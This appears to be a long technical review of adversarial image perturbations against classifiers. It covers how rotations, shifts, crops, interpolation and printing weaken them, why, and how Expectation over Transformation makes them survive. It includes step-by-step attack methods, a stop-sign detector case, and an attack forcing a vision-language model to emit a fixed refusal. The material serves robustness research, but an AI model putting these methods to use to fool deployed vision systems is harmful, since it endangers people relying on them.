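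Among the selected pictures, the model correctly labelled 93.1 per cent of the photographs after the least-likely-label attack with a budget of 2, and 92.2 per cent of the photographs of unaltered pictures, so this attack had no measurable effect once the pictures were printed and photographed. For the single-step attack with a budget of 16, the model correctly labelled 5.1 per cent of the photographs, compared with 81.8 per cent without the perturbation, so most of the attack's effect survived.

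The perturbation may be weaker even when the classifier still gives the wrong label. In the same single-step experiment, the correct label returned to first place in 5.1 per cent of the photographs and to the top five in 39.4 per cent. Before printing, it was not in the top five for any of these pictures.

The samples were small. With random pictures and a budget of 16, the single-step rate of 12.5 per cent means that roughly six of about 50 successful attacks were destroyed.

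To separate the causes, Kurakin and colleagues also applied individual transformations to 1,000 digital images with a perturbation budget of 16. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5 per cent of the untargeted attacks and less than 20 per cent of the least-likely-label attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80 to 90 per cent of the iterative attacks. They did not include rotation, shifting or resizing in these tests.

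### Small zooms, shifts and crops

A much smaller change can remove the effect for a single picture. In 2017, OpenAI showed a perturbed photograph of a cat that Inception v3 labeled "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the most probable label again.

Inception v3 takes pictures 299 pixels wide. Enlarging the cat picture by 0.2 per cent around its centre moves the left and right edges by about 0.3 pixels and the corners, which move furthest, by about 0.4. But the computer still has to recalculate nearly every pixel by blending neighbouring ones. This single example shows that such a small zoom can undo an attack, but not how often it does.

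For handwritten digits, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, measured the loss on 10,000 adversarial pictures made with the fast gradient sign method. They imitated what a scanner does to a document, and the LeNet network labelled these shares of the digits correctly:

| Transformation | Unaltered digits | Adversarial digits |
|---|---|---|
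| None | 99.0% | 0% |
| Shift by one pixel | 95.0% | 65.3% |
| Crop from 28 × 28 to 27 × 27 pixels, then enlarge to 28 × 28 | 98.4% | 78.3% |
| Blur | 98.7% | 58.6% |
| Noise | 99.0% | 28.4% |
| All four | 97.7% | 79.7% |

The network mislabelled every adversarial digit before the transformation, so the last column is in effect a destruction rate. The shift and the crop restored far more correct labels than the noise did. Averaging the network's predictions over five such crops raised the share of digits labelled correctly to 90.9 per cent.

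A one-pixel shift is 3.6 per cent of the width of a digit image, the same proportion as eight pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The crop enlarges the image by 3.7 per cent, about 18 times the zoom in OpenAI's example.

The perturbations were also as weak as possible, because the attackers had raised ε for each digit only until the label changed. The margin was therefore barely below zero, and a small increase in it could restore the correct label. An attacker could use a larger ε, so the experiment doesn't support Graese and colleagues' broad conclusion that adversarial examples are an "academic curiosity" when the task is to read text.

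*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) reports how much larger a perturbation has to be to cause an error after the picture has been cropped or shifted. In six settings, it had to be 5.0 to 25.9 times as large after a crop around the object, and 3.0 to 18.2 times as large after a single shift. By this measure, cropping and shifting weaken a perturbation, but a larger budget can compensate. In the results for printed pictures, too, less of the effect was lost as the budget grew.

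### Rotating digits

Dang and Matsui (2019) tested rotation on LeNet-5 in *Image Transformation can make Neural Networks more robust against Adversarial Examples*. Their attack used 20 steps of 0.01, so no pixel could change by more than 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale. They made the network classify ten handwritten 1s as 8s, with probabilities between 95.8 and 97.6 per cent, and then rotated each picture by up to 90 degrees.

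The rotation that worked best ranged from 10 to 38 degrees, depending on the digit. At these angles, the network gave the correct digit a probability of at least 90 per cent in nine cases, but only 48.7 per cent in the tenth. Ten 6s were also attacked so that the network read them as 9s. In the example described in detail, rotating the image by 28 degrees made the network read it as a 6 again, with a probability of 100 per cent.

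The method overstates the loss because it picks the best angle for each picture, which requires knowing which digit the picture shows. The results show that a suitable angle usually existed, but not how many attacks a rotation by, say, 20 degrees would destroy. Measuring that would require choosing one angle in advance and applying it to every picture. The rotations are also large, since a photograph tilted by 30 degrees would look crooked.

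### Gradients averaged over noise

The way an attacker computes the gradient also affects the loss. Most attacks compute it at a single point, where it can differ sharply from the gradient a short distance away. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with the average

G = (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓJ(x + ξᵢ),

where each ξᵢ is a different pattern of random noise. They used 20 noise patterns (m = 20) with a standard deviation of 15 brightness steps. The attack then follows the signs of G instead of the signs of a single gradient.

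Wu and colleagues computed perturbations on DenseNet-121 with a budget of 15 and tested them on another network, ResNet-34, after rotation, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Perturbations made with averaged gradients had much lower destruction rates than those made with ordinary gradients. Averaging only over noise also helped against rotation, blur and compression. Wu and colleagues plot the rates without stating the numbers, so the exact improvement under rotation isn't known.

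These rates also aren't directly comparable with those for Inception v3, because they include only perturbations that had already fooled a network other than the one they were computed on. Such perturbations may be sturdier than average to begin with.

### Shifting only the perturbation

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) shifted the perturbations rather than the pictures. They used photographs in ten broad classes, such as "bird", "truck" and "fungus", each made up of six ImageNet classes. Their network, a ResNet-18, correctly labelled 95.7 per cent of unaltered test pictures.

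Park and colleagues computed per-image perturbations for 256 test pictures, using ten steps of PGD with "bird" as the target label and limiting either the Euclidean length to 6 or the largest change to 8/255. They shifted each perturbation over its own picture in steps of four pixels, horizontally and vertically, wrapping anything that left the frame around to the opposite side. For comparison, they shifted ten universal perturbations of the same size over all 256 pictures.

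Per-image perturbations of this size always succeeded without a shift, but their success rate fell to 10 per cent after a shift of more than eight pixels. This is chance level, because the ten classes are of equal size and about a tenth of the pictures show a bird anyway. The per-image perturbations had therefore lost all their targeted effect, while the universal ones still succeeded well above chance after various shifts. The results were similar when pixels that left the frame did not return on the other side. Park and colleagues also repeated the test on CIFAR-10 to check that the pattern was general.

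The 10 per cent is the share of pictures that the network labelled "bird", not a destruction rate. It doesn't measure how many of the other pictures the network labelled correctly, since a shifted perturbation could still make the network mistake a truck for a boat.

Park and colleagues offer a short argument for why universal perturbations should tolerate shifts. Let δ be a universal perturbation, T a shift to the right and T⁻¹ the same shift to the left:

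1. A shifted photograph is still an ordinary photograph, so δ should also fool the model on T(x). The model therefore mislabels T(x) + δ.
2. Shifting this altered picture back to the left gives x + T⁻¹(δ).
3. If shifting a picture doesn't change the model's label, the model mislabels x + T⁻¹(δ) as well.

The shifted perturbation T⁻¹(δ) therefore also works on x, and the same holds for other pictures and shifts. For a per-image perturbation, the argument fails at the first step, because δ isn't guaranteed to work on T(x). The argument also assumes that the model's labels don't depend on position. Real models meet this condition only approximately, which may be one reason shifted universal perturbations keep only part of their effect.

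Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 80 × 80 pixels out of a universal perturbation and tested each patch alone. The most successful patches were the ones a person could most easily recognise as part of the target class, such as a faint bird's head. A bird's head can appear almost anywhere in a photograph, so a network that has learned to recognise one probably responds to it in many positions.

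### Sensitive to position but rich in information

If a per-image perturbation loses its effect after a small shift, it might seem to be little more than noise fitted to one picture. Park and colleagues tested whether it contains information that another network can learn from:

1. For each training picture, they chose one of the ten classes at random.
2. They added a perturbation that made the original network assign that class.
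3. They gave the picture the chosen class as its new label, so a picture of a truck could have the label "bird".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

Only the perturbations connect the training pictures with their labels, because the visible contents have nothing to do with the randomly chosen classes. Park and colleagues did the same with universal perturbations, using only pictures on which the perturbation had succeeded and keeping the two training sets comparable in size. The new networks labelled these shares of the unaltered test pictures correctly:

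| Pictures and limit | Trained on per-image perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-class ImageNet, Euclidean length 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten-class ImageNet, largest change 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Random guessing would be correct 10 per cent of the time. Per-image perturbations therefore contain much more information about the classes than universal ones, even though shifts weaken them more. They also fooled independently trained networks more often, for every target class.

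The information decreases as more pictures share a perturbation. The new network's accuracy was 74.5 per cent with one picture per perturbation, 57.1 per cent with two, 34.3 per cent with 16 and 19.1 per cent with 256. The smaller share of the budget available to each picture doesn't explain the decline by itself, because per-image perturbations with half the Euclidean length still gave 76.6 per cent.

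Park and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped and rotated the altered pictures while training the new networks, which moved each picture and its perturbation together rather than moving the perturbation alone. The networks still learned enough from the per-image perturbations to reach 74.5 per cent, so some useful information must survive these movements, at least for a network that sees many versions of each picture during training. The result doesn't show whether the original network would still assign the target label after one such crop or rotation.

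### Models that take pictures and text

More recently, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, attacked InternVL-2.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures. They perturbed the picture, with a budget of 16/255, to make the model reply "Sorry, I cannot assist with it" to any question. They counted the attack as successful only if the reply matched this sentence exactly.

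The study compared four white-box attacks. MIM is an iterative attack that adds momentum, so each step also depends on earlier gradients. VMA uses the optimiser Adam, which adjusts the step size for each pixel. Attention Hijacking, the new method, adds a term to the loss that makes the model rely more on the picture and less on the question as it writes its reply. None of the four includes rotations or crops in its optimisation. For the question used to compute the perturbation, the success rates were:

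| Attack | No transformation | Noise | JPEG | Rotation | Centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80.0% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| MIM | 83.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% |
| VMA | 67.0% | 62.0% | 53.0% | 56.0% | 57.0% |
| Attention Hijacking | 100.0% | 89.4% | 75.8% | 81.0% | 80.0% |

Rotation reduced the number of successful attacks by 13 to 19 per cent, and cropping reduced it by 11 to 20 per cent. Neither clearly reduced it more than the other transformations did. For Attention Hijacking, JPEG compression caused the largest reduction, 24 per cent.

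The loss was larger when the question changed as well. For Attention Hijacking, the success rates were:

| Question | No transformation | Noise | JPEG | Rotation | Centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the attack | 100.0% | 89.4% | 75.8% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| Reworded | 99.6% | 85.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% | 78.2% |
| Unrelated | 99.6% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 74.0% |

When the question was unrelated and the image was not transformed, the attack worked almost every time, but rotation then reduced its successes by 29 per cent instead of 19. Changing the question can therefore make a perturbation more sensitive to rotation, even if the change barely affects the attack by itself. The other three attacks rarely worked with unrelated questions, even without a transformation. PGD succeeded in 1.2 per cent of cases without a transformation and 0.9 per cent after rotation, so its low success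 rate was mostly due to the new question.

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 75.2 per cent for Attention Hijacking with unrelated questions across all transformations, but this includes the untransformed pictures. Without them, the average is 69.1 per cent. The VMA row is also uncertain, because another comparison in the paper, apparently with the same model and target reply, puts its success rate without a transformation at 94 per cent rather than 67.

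These losses are much smaller than those of the targeted attack on printed pictures, which lost 72 to 88 per cent of its successes with the same budget. But this doesn't show that models of this kind are easier to fool with rotated pictures. The model and the attacks were different, and printing and photographing a picture damages it in several ways. Wang and colleagues also don't give the angle of the rotation or the size of the crop in describing their test, and a rotation by 2 degrees would be a very different test from one by 30.

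## Why can so small a movement undo the attack?

An attacker fits a per-image perturbation to the model's gradient for one picture in one position. When the picture moves, the perturbation moves with it, but in real models the gradient doesn't change in exactly the same way. The increases and decreases in pixel values then no longer all match the signs of the gradient, so part of their effect cancels out.

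### The effect before and after a movement

To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where g is the input gradient. This sum is the inner product of the two lists, written ⟨g, δ⟩. A movement T, such as a shift, turns x + δ into Tx + Tδ, because moving a sum of two lists gives the same result as moving each list and then adding them. The perturbation's effect is therefore

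before the movement: ⟨∇J(x), δ⟩
after the movement: ⟨∇J(Tx), Tδ⟩.

Take a row of four pixels with the gradient (−2, 1, 0.5, −0.5) and a budget of 1. The sign step is (−1, 1, 1, −1), and it raises the loss by 4. Shifting the row one pixel to the right, with wrap-around, turns the perturbation into (−1, −1, 1, 1). What happens to the effect depends on the gradient at the shifted picture:

| Gradient after the shift | Values | Effect |
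|---|---|---|
| Moves with the picture | (−0.5, −2, 1, 0.5) | 4 |
| Stays in place | (−2, 1, 0.5, −0.5) | 1 |

The second row describes a linear classifier, such as the one for handwritten 3s and 7s, because its weights are the same for every picture.

The first row describes a model that treats all positions alike. A layer is equivariant if moving its input moves its output by the same amount, and a model is invariant if moving the picture leaves its output unchanged. Equivariant layers followed by a sum over all positions make an invariant model. For such a model, J(Tz) = J(z) for every picture z. The altered picture x + δ is one of these pictures, so

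J(T(x + δ)) = J(x + δ),

and the attack keeps its whole effect. This holds exactly, not only to first order.

If a movement restores the correct label, the model isn't invariant to that movement for that picture. But this doesn't explain why movement changes the labels of adversarial pictures so much more often than those of ordinary ones. In the test by Graese and colleagues, a one-pixel shift restored most of LeNet's correct labels for adversarial digits but hardly lowered its accuracy on unaltered ones.

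If only the perturbation moves, its effect becomes ⟨∇J(x), Tδ⟩, because the gradient stays in place with the picture. This can make the perturbation ineffective even against a perfectly invariant model. Park and colleagues shifted per-image perturbations over still pictures, and the attacks' success fell to chance. Their test therefore measured how little the gradient resembles a shifted copy of itself. If the gradient looks like noise, its sign at one pixel gives no information about its sign a few pixels away. The shifted perturbation is then no better than one with random signs, which was 388 times weaker in the linear example for an AlexNet-sized picture.

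### How far the pixels move

A rotation by a small angle θ, measured in radians, moves a point at distance r from the centre by about rθ. In a 224-pixel picture, a rotation of two degrees (0.035 radians) moves the middle of each edge, 112 pixels from the centre, by about 3.9 pixels and the corners by 5.5. Only the pixels within about 14 pixels of the centre, or 1.3 per cent of the picture, move by less than half a pixel. The zoom in OpenAI's cat picture moved the edges by only about 0.3 pixels.

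Whether such a distance matters depends on how fine the perturbation is. Suppose the perturbation is a striped pattern with f cycles per pixel, so it repeats every 1/f pixels, and the gradient has the same stripes. If the pattern shifts by s pixels while the gradient stays in place, a fraction cos(2πfs) of the effect remains. A one-pixel shift leaves 98 per cent of the effect if the stripes repeat every 32 pixels, but none if they repeat every four. With the four-pixel stripes, a two-pixel shift makes the fraction −1, so the perturbation lowers the loss as much as it originally raised it. A 2-degree rotation moves different parts of the picture by 0 to 5.5 pixels, so such fine stripes would help the attack in some places and hinder it in others.

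### What interpolation removes

After most rotations and zooms, the new pixel positions fall between the old ones, so the computer interpolates their values. In the simplest case, a half-pixel shift, linear interpolation replaces each value with the average of two neighbours. A perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε then disappears, because every average is zero.

In general, averaging two neighbours in a pattern of f cycles per pixel leaves a share of |cos πf| of its strength:

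| Pattern | f | After a half-pixel shift | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| +ε, +ε, −ε, −ε | 0.25 | +ε, 0, −ε, 0 | 71% |
| Repeats every 20 pixels | 0.05 | almost unchanged | 99% |

Interpolation therefore hardly affects large shapes, such as the outline of a dog, but it can erase the finest details of a perturbation.

Shifts by other fractions of a pixel do less damage. With linear interpolation, an alternating pattern shifted by 0.3 pixels keeps 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40 per cent of its strength. The zoom in the cat example moved the edges of the image by 0.3 pixels and the centre not at all, so a checkerboard pattern would have kept about half of its strength on average. This loss would be more than enough to undo an attack that had only just succeeded.

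These shares follow from arithmetic, but how much they matter in a real attack depends on how much of the perturbation is such fine detail. Tests by Kurakin and colleagues offer indirect evidence that fine detail matters. Blur, which also averages neighbouring pixels, was among the transformations that destroyed many of their iterative attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast destroyed few.

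The result for invariant models still holds with interpolation. If a model gave the same output before and after every half-pixel shift of this kind, it couldn't respond to alternating stripes, because the shift erases them, so an attacker would gain nothing by using them.

### Where models lose equivariance

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. If a dog's ear moves one pixel to the right, so does the filter's response, and the total over all positions stays the same. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain how subsampling breaks this property. Many layers subsample to save computation, keeping only some of the responses, for example every second one. Suppose a filter responds only when the ear is exactly in its centre, and the layer keeps only the even positions. Moving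 the ear from position 4 to position 5 then changes the total from 1 to 0.

The effect of subsampling multiplies across layers. In InceptionResNetV2, an ImageNet classifier, the total subsampling factor is 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 shifts.

Blurring the responses before subsampling helps, but doesn't guarantee invariance. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, blurring turns a single response into the values 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Keeping every second value then leaves either 4 and 4 or 1, 6 and 1, depending on the response's position. Both sets add up to 8. But if the next layer sets all values up to 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6.

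Azulay and Weiss also shifted 1,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures by one pixel. With the kind of crop used in training, the label changed for about 5 to 14 per cent of the pictures, depending on the network. When they shrank the pictures and placed them on a black background, the label changed for up to about 30 per cent. To isolate the cause, they trained two similar networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both were about 80 per cent accurate, but only the network without subsampling was completely invariant to shifts.

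Vision transformers have a similar problem because they cut the picture into a fixed grid of square patches, often 16 pixels wide. A one-pixel shift moves a column of pixels from each patch into the next, so the contents of every patch change. In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) identify position encodings, which add information about each patch's location, and windowed attention, which compares patches only within fixed blocks, as further causes. They found that three ordinary transformers gave a picture and its shifted copy the same label in 86 to 91 per cent of cases, and they raised this to 100 per cent by redesigning these parts. In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) also reached 100 per cent with four other transformers.

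A guarantee for whole pixels doesn't extend to fractions of a pixel, which are what rotations and zooms mostly produce. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, compared three versions of a small transformer, XCiT-Nano, by the share of pictures that kept their label after a random shift:

| Version | Whole-pixel shifts | Half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| Redesigned for whole-pixel shifts | 100.0% | 87.5% |
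| Redesigned for fractional shifts | 99.2% | 98.7% |

Ding and colleagues say that the normalisation layers and the layers that process each patch separately are equivariant, but Michaeli and Soudry show that the standard versions of both break equivariance for fractional shifts. Michaeli and Soudry's own design is slow to train. A larger version took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original.

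The shifts in this table wrap around, so pixels that leave on one side return on the other. When a camera turns slightly, a column of pixels disappears and a new one enters. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested AFC, a convolutional network whose output stays the same after wrap-around shifts. They searched for the one-pixel camera-like shifts that would affect each picture. Such a shift could change the label for 2.7 per cent of pictures, and for about 10 per cent it could change which other picture had the most similar internal features. Because wrap-around shifts don't affect AFC, the new pixels at the border must cause these changes. For DINOv2, a widely used transformer without such a guarantee, the figures were about 6.5 and 38 per cent.

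Rotation is a harder case because ordinary convolution isn't equivariant to it. A filter for vertical edges responds less strongly when the edge tilts. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that rotations and shifts could fool state-of-the-art classifiers without any pixel perturbation.

Models also learn some invariance from training on randomly cropped pictures, but Azulay and Weiss found that this works mainly for pictures that resemble the training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical pictures, but it changed the label of the least typical ones in nearly 30 per cent of cases. This may be one reason adversarial pictures are so sensitive to shifts, since a model that tolerates shifts of dogs won't necessarily tolerate shifts of a pattern that was absent from its training. This is an inference,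 because Azulay and Weiss used only unperturbed pictures.

### Attacks that stop just past the boundary

Some attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so even a slight loss of effect can undo them. Let M be the picture's margin before the attack, E the amount by which the perturbation lowers it, and ρ the share of E that survives the movement. If the movement doesn't change the picture's own margin, the margin afterwards is

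M − ρE.

The model still misreads the picture only if ρ is greater than M/E. For the dog picture, with its margin of 0.8, the minimum share depends on how far past the boundary the attack has gone:

| Effect of the perturbation | Margin after the attack | Share that must survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.816 (2 per cent more than necessary) | −0.016 | 98% |
| 1.6 | −0.8 | 50% |
| 5.9 | −5.1 | 14% |

The first row corresponds to DeepFool, which multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02. An attack that uses its whole budget can be closer to the last row. For an ordinary dog picture, the correct label usually scores well above the others, which would explain why a small movement rarely changes the predicted label.

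A thin margin probably contributed to the large losses in the test on digits, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, perturbations had to be 3.0 to 18.2 times as large to cause an error after a shift. If the effect grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, only 5 to 33 per cent of it remained after the shift. A loss that large would also undo many attacks that had gone well past the boundary. The estimate is rough because the linear approximation becomes less accurate as perturbations grow.

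On the printed pictures, the iterative attacks lost more of their effect where the model had misclassified the picture with high confidence. This is further evidence that thin margins are not the only cause. A large margin doesn't help the attack if ρ is very small.

### Which causes experiments have isolated

Subsampling and borders have the clearest experimental support. In each case, researchers changed one factor and measured the effect on labels or features. But they used ordinary pictures, not attacked ones, so it is still an inference that either factor helps destroy attacks. The calculations show that interpolation and thin margins can also undo an attack, but not how often they do, so their contributions are inferred too.

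Interpolation isn't necessary to undo the attack, because a shift by a whole pixel needs none and still restored most of the labels in the test on digits. New content at the border is also an unlikely cause there, since handwritten digits have a plain background. LeNet itself is a more likely cause. As Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, LeNet and AlexNet end in fully connected layers instead of a sum over all positions. These layers have separate weights for each position, so shifting a digit changes which weights apply to it. The digit test can't separate this cause from the thin margin, because both were present.

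### Why patterns for many pictures tolerate movement

A universal attack follows the average gradient over many pictures. The parts of the gradient specific to single pictures point in different directions and largely cancel out. If they were independent, averaging over 10,000 pictures would shrink them to about 1 per cent of their size in one picture. The remaining gradient reflects what the model responds to in most pictures, whatever they show and wherever the objects are. Optimising over pictures with objects in different places is similar to shifting the pattern during optimisation, because moving a picture under a fixed pattern aligns them the same way as moving the pattern in the opposite direction.

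Park and colleagues' argument, described earlier, assumes that a shifted photograph is as ordinary as the original and that the model is roughly invariant to the shift. Azulay and Weiss give a reason to doubt the first assumption, at least for large shifts. Photographers tend to place objects at similar positions and sizes in ImageNet pictures. For example, nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face.

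If both assumptions held exactly, the average gradient would also be the same at every pixel of a given colour. To first order, the best universal pattern would then be a uniform change in brightness or colour. The patterns Park and colleagues found contain shapes such as birds' heads, so the first-order account can't fully explain them.

Park and colleagues extend their argument to any transformation that leaves the population of pictures unchanged. Mirroring would be an example, since a mirrored photograph of a bird looks just as natural. Turning photographs upside down would change that population, so the argument gives no reason to expect a universal perturbation to still work afterward.

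In another test, they computed perturbations over many randomly altered copies of a single picture. The results resembled universal perturbations, though the shapes were less distinct. Varying one picture can therefore produce some of the same features as using many different pictures.

### Invariance can make a model easier to attack

The derivation predicts that a more invariant model would be less safe against perturbations that move with the picture, because the attack would survive the movement. Singla and colleagues also found that invariance can reduce the size of the perturbation an attacker needs.

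Their simplest example has two pictures of d pixels on a grey background with the value 0. One has a white dot with the value 1, and the other has a black dot with the value −1. A linear classifier that looks only at the dot's position gives the wrong answer once the dot's value crosses 0, so the attacker needs a change of Euclidean length 1. A classifier that must recognise the dot anywhere has to weight all pixels equally, so it can use only their sum, which is 1 or −1. The attacker can bring this sum to zero by changing each pixel by 1/d. The Euclidean length of this change is

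√(d × 1/d²) = 1/√d,

or about 0.036 for a picture of 28 × 28 pixels. The perturbation is also the same at every pixel, so no wrap-around shift can weaken it.

Singla and colleagues then trained networks on handwritten digits, varying only the padding around the picture to control how invariant the networks were. Without padding, 18 per cent of digits kept their label after a random shift, compared with 98 per cent with full padding. The more invariant networks were less accurate under PGD. The same pattern appeared in larger networks. AlexNet was less invariant than newer convolutional networks and lost less accuracy under attack, and two vision transformers were less invariant and more robust than two convolutional networks. But these larger networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invariance.

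The effect also depends on the data. On an artificial data set of waves, where shifting an example only produces combinations of waves already in its class, the invariant network was more robust than a fully connected one. With 50 examples per class, the attacker needed an average perturbation of 0.272 to fool the invariant network and 0.129 to fool the fully connected one.

Singla and colleagues also cite experiments by Kamath and others in which networks trained or designed to be more rotation-invariant became less resistant to pixel attacks. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) found no significant protection against the fast gradient sign method or DeepFool in networks designed to handle rotation.

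*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves a related trade-off in a simple statistical model. Each example belongs to one of two classes and has one strong value, close to +1 or −1 depending on the class, at a known position. It also has many weak values whose averages differ only slightly between the classes. Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, each with an average of +0.03 or −0.03 depending on the class and random noise of standard deviation 1. Their sum averages +300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign almost always matches the class.

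A classifier that uses this sum tolerates movement because the order of the weak values doesn't affect the sum. But an attacker can reverse their average by changing each value by only 0.06. A classifier that uses the strong value resists these small changes but fails when the attacker moves that value to another position. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, as the number of positions grows, no classifier's average accuracy over the two attacks can be much better than guessing.

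The trade-off was milder in networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, where training against both kinds of attack usually raised the error rate by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against only one. A destruction rate measures how often a movement corrects an error, but in these experiments the attacker chooses the movement that causes the most errors, so movement can also help an attacker who controls it. Combining a smaller rotation or shift with a weaker pixel perturbation did more damage than either attack at full strength.

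## Can a perturbation be made to survive rotation, shifts and a camera?

An attacker can make a perturbation survive many movements by including those movements in the optimisation, but the perturbation usually has to be larger. Researchers established this during a dispute about self-driving cars. The dispute began when Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that adversarial pictures pose little danger to a vehicle because its camera keeps moving.

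### The claim about moving cameras

Lu and colleagues photographed 180 stop signs from a car window. They mainly attacked YOLO, a detector. Unlike a classifier, a detector must find the objects in a scene, draw a box around each and label it. They cropped the photographs to the signs and perturbed them with a single signed step, repeated signed steps or L-BFGS. The single step changed each pixel value by 51 brightness levels, a fifth of the scale, to make the attack as strong as possible.

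They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, roughly equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away. The destruction rates were:

| Attack | Computed on YOLO: 0.5 m / 1.5 m | Computed on a classifier: 0.5 m / 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 78% / 82% | 70% / 22% |
| Repeated steps | 32% / 86% | 60% / 67% |
| L-BFGS | 51% / 93% | 90% / 100% |

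According to the paper's caption, YOLO was the only detector used, so the perturbations in the last column were apparently tested on a model they weren't made for. The samples are also small. The rates match shares of the unaltered prints YOLO detected at the same distance. It detected 65 and 28 out of 100 for the first column, and 20 and 9 out of 30 for the second, so the 22 per cent is probably two prints out of nine.

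At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and between 27 and 33 per cent of the signs perturbed to attack it. The perturbations had no measurable effect at this distance, but the detector missed most signs even without them.

Lu and colleagues also attached large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector misclassified one perturbed sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a car could take a majority vote over many frames. They had less evidence about camera angle. In one small test at about 20 centimetres, the detector reported a toilet at a single angle, and they acknowledged that they had yet to do a proper experiment.

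All these perturbations were computed for a digital picture in one fixed position, so the experiment showed only that ordinary attacks often fail when the camera moves. It did not test whether an attacker who planned for the movement would do better.

### Expectation over Transformation

OpenAI answered with a new version of the cat picture that a tiny zoom had restored. This one stayed adversarial at every scale in the chosen range, and a further version also survived rotations and shifts. The method is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) describe in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. For a target label t, the attacker looks for the δ that solves

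minimise over δ the average over T of J(T(x + δ), t), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where T is a movement drawn at random from a range the attacker has chosen. An ordinary targeted attack is the special case in which T always leaves the picture where it is. Athalye and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a penalty on the visible difference, so a weight λ has to balance size against success, like the constant c in earlier attacks.

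With a fixed budget, the algorithm is PGD with an extra average:

1. Draw m random transformations, such as a rotation by 7 degrees with a zoom of 1.1.
2. Apply each one to the current altered picture and compute the loss.
3. Carry each gradient back through the model and then through the transformation, to the pixels of the unmoved picture.
4. Average the m gradients.
5. Take a small step that lowers the average loss, and clip the result to the budget and the pixel scale.
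6. Repeat with new random transformations.

The third step makes the gradients comparable. If a transformation shifts the image three pixels to the right, the backward pass shifts the gradient three pixels to the left. Each entry in the gradient then shows how one value in the original image affects the loss after the transformation.

A picture with three pixels and three positions shows what the averaging achieves. Let a, b and c be the changes to the pixels, each between −1 and 1, and let the margin be 0.8 before the attack:

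| Position | Margin | With (1, −1, 1) | With (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 − (−a + b + c) | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Centre | 0.8 − (a − b + c) | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| Right | 0.8 − (a + b − c) | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The perturbation (1, −1, 1) is the best one for the centre, but it makes the correct label safer in the other two positions. Averaging the three gradients gives every pixel equal weight and leads to (1, 1, 1), which works in all three positions but has only a third of the effect in the centre. An attacker needs a budget above 0.27 to succeed in the centre alone and above 0.8 to succeed in all three positions.

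This is the same conflict as the one between per-image and universal perturbations, except that it involves different positions of one image instead of different images. Athalye and colleagues likewise describe their result as a perturbation of one image that is universal over transformations.

### Results on pictures and printed objects

Athalye and colleagues first attacked Inception v3 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target label. They sampled rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scales from 0.9 to 1.4, shifts that kept the picture in the frame, noise and brightness changes. They then tested each altered picture under 1,000 new transformations from the same ranges. On average, the model gave the target label 96.4 per cent of the time and the correct label 0.9 per cent of the time. For the unaltered pictures, it was correct 70.0 per cent of the time.

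For three-dimensional objects, the attacker changes the texture, the picture wrapped around the object's surface, and the transformation is the rendering of the object. Athalye and colleagues tested ten digital models, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 targets each. The objects could face in any direction, and the camera was between 2.5 and 3.0 units away. The average success rate was 83.4 per cent, but it varied widely between objects and targets.

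They also printed two objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down. To prepare for this, they had added camera noise, lighting and printing errors to the random transformations:

| Printed object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target "rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target "espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

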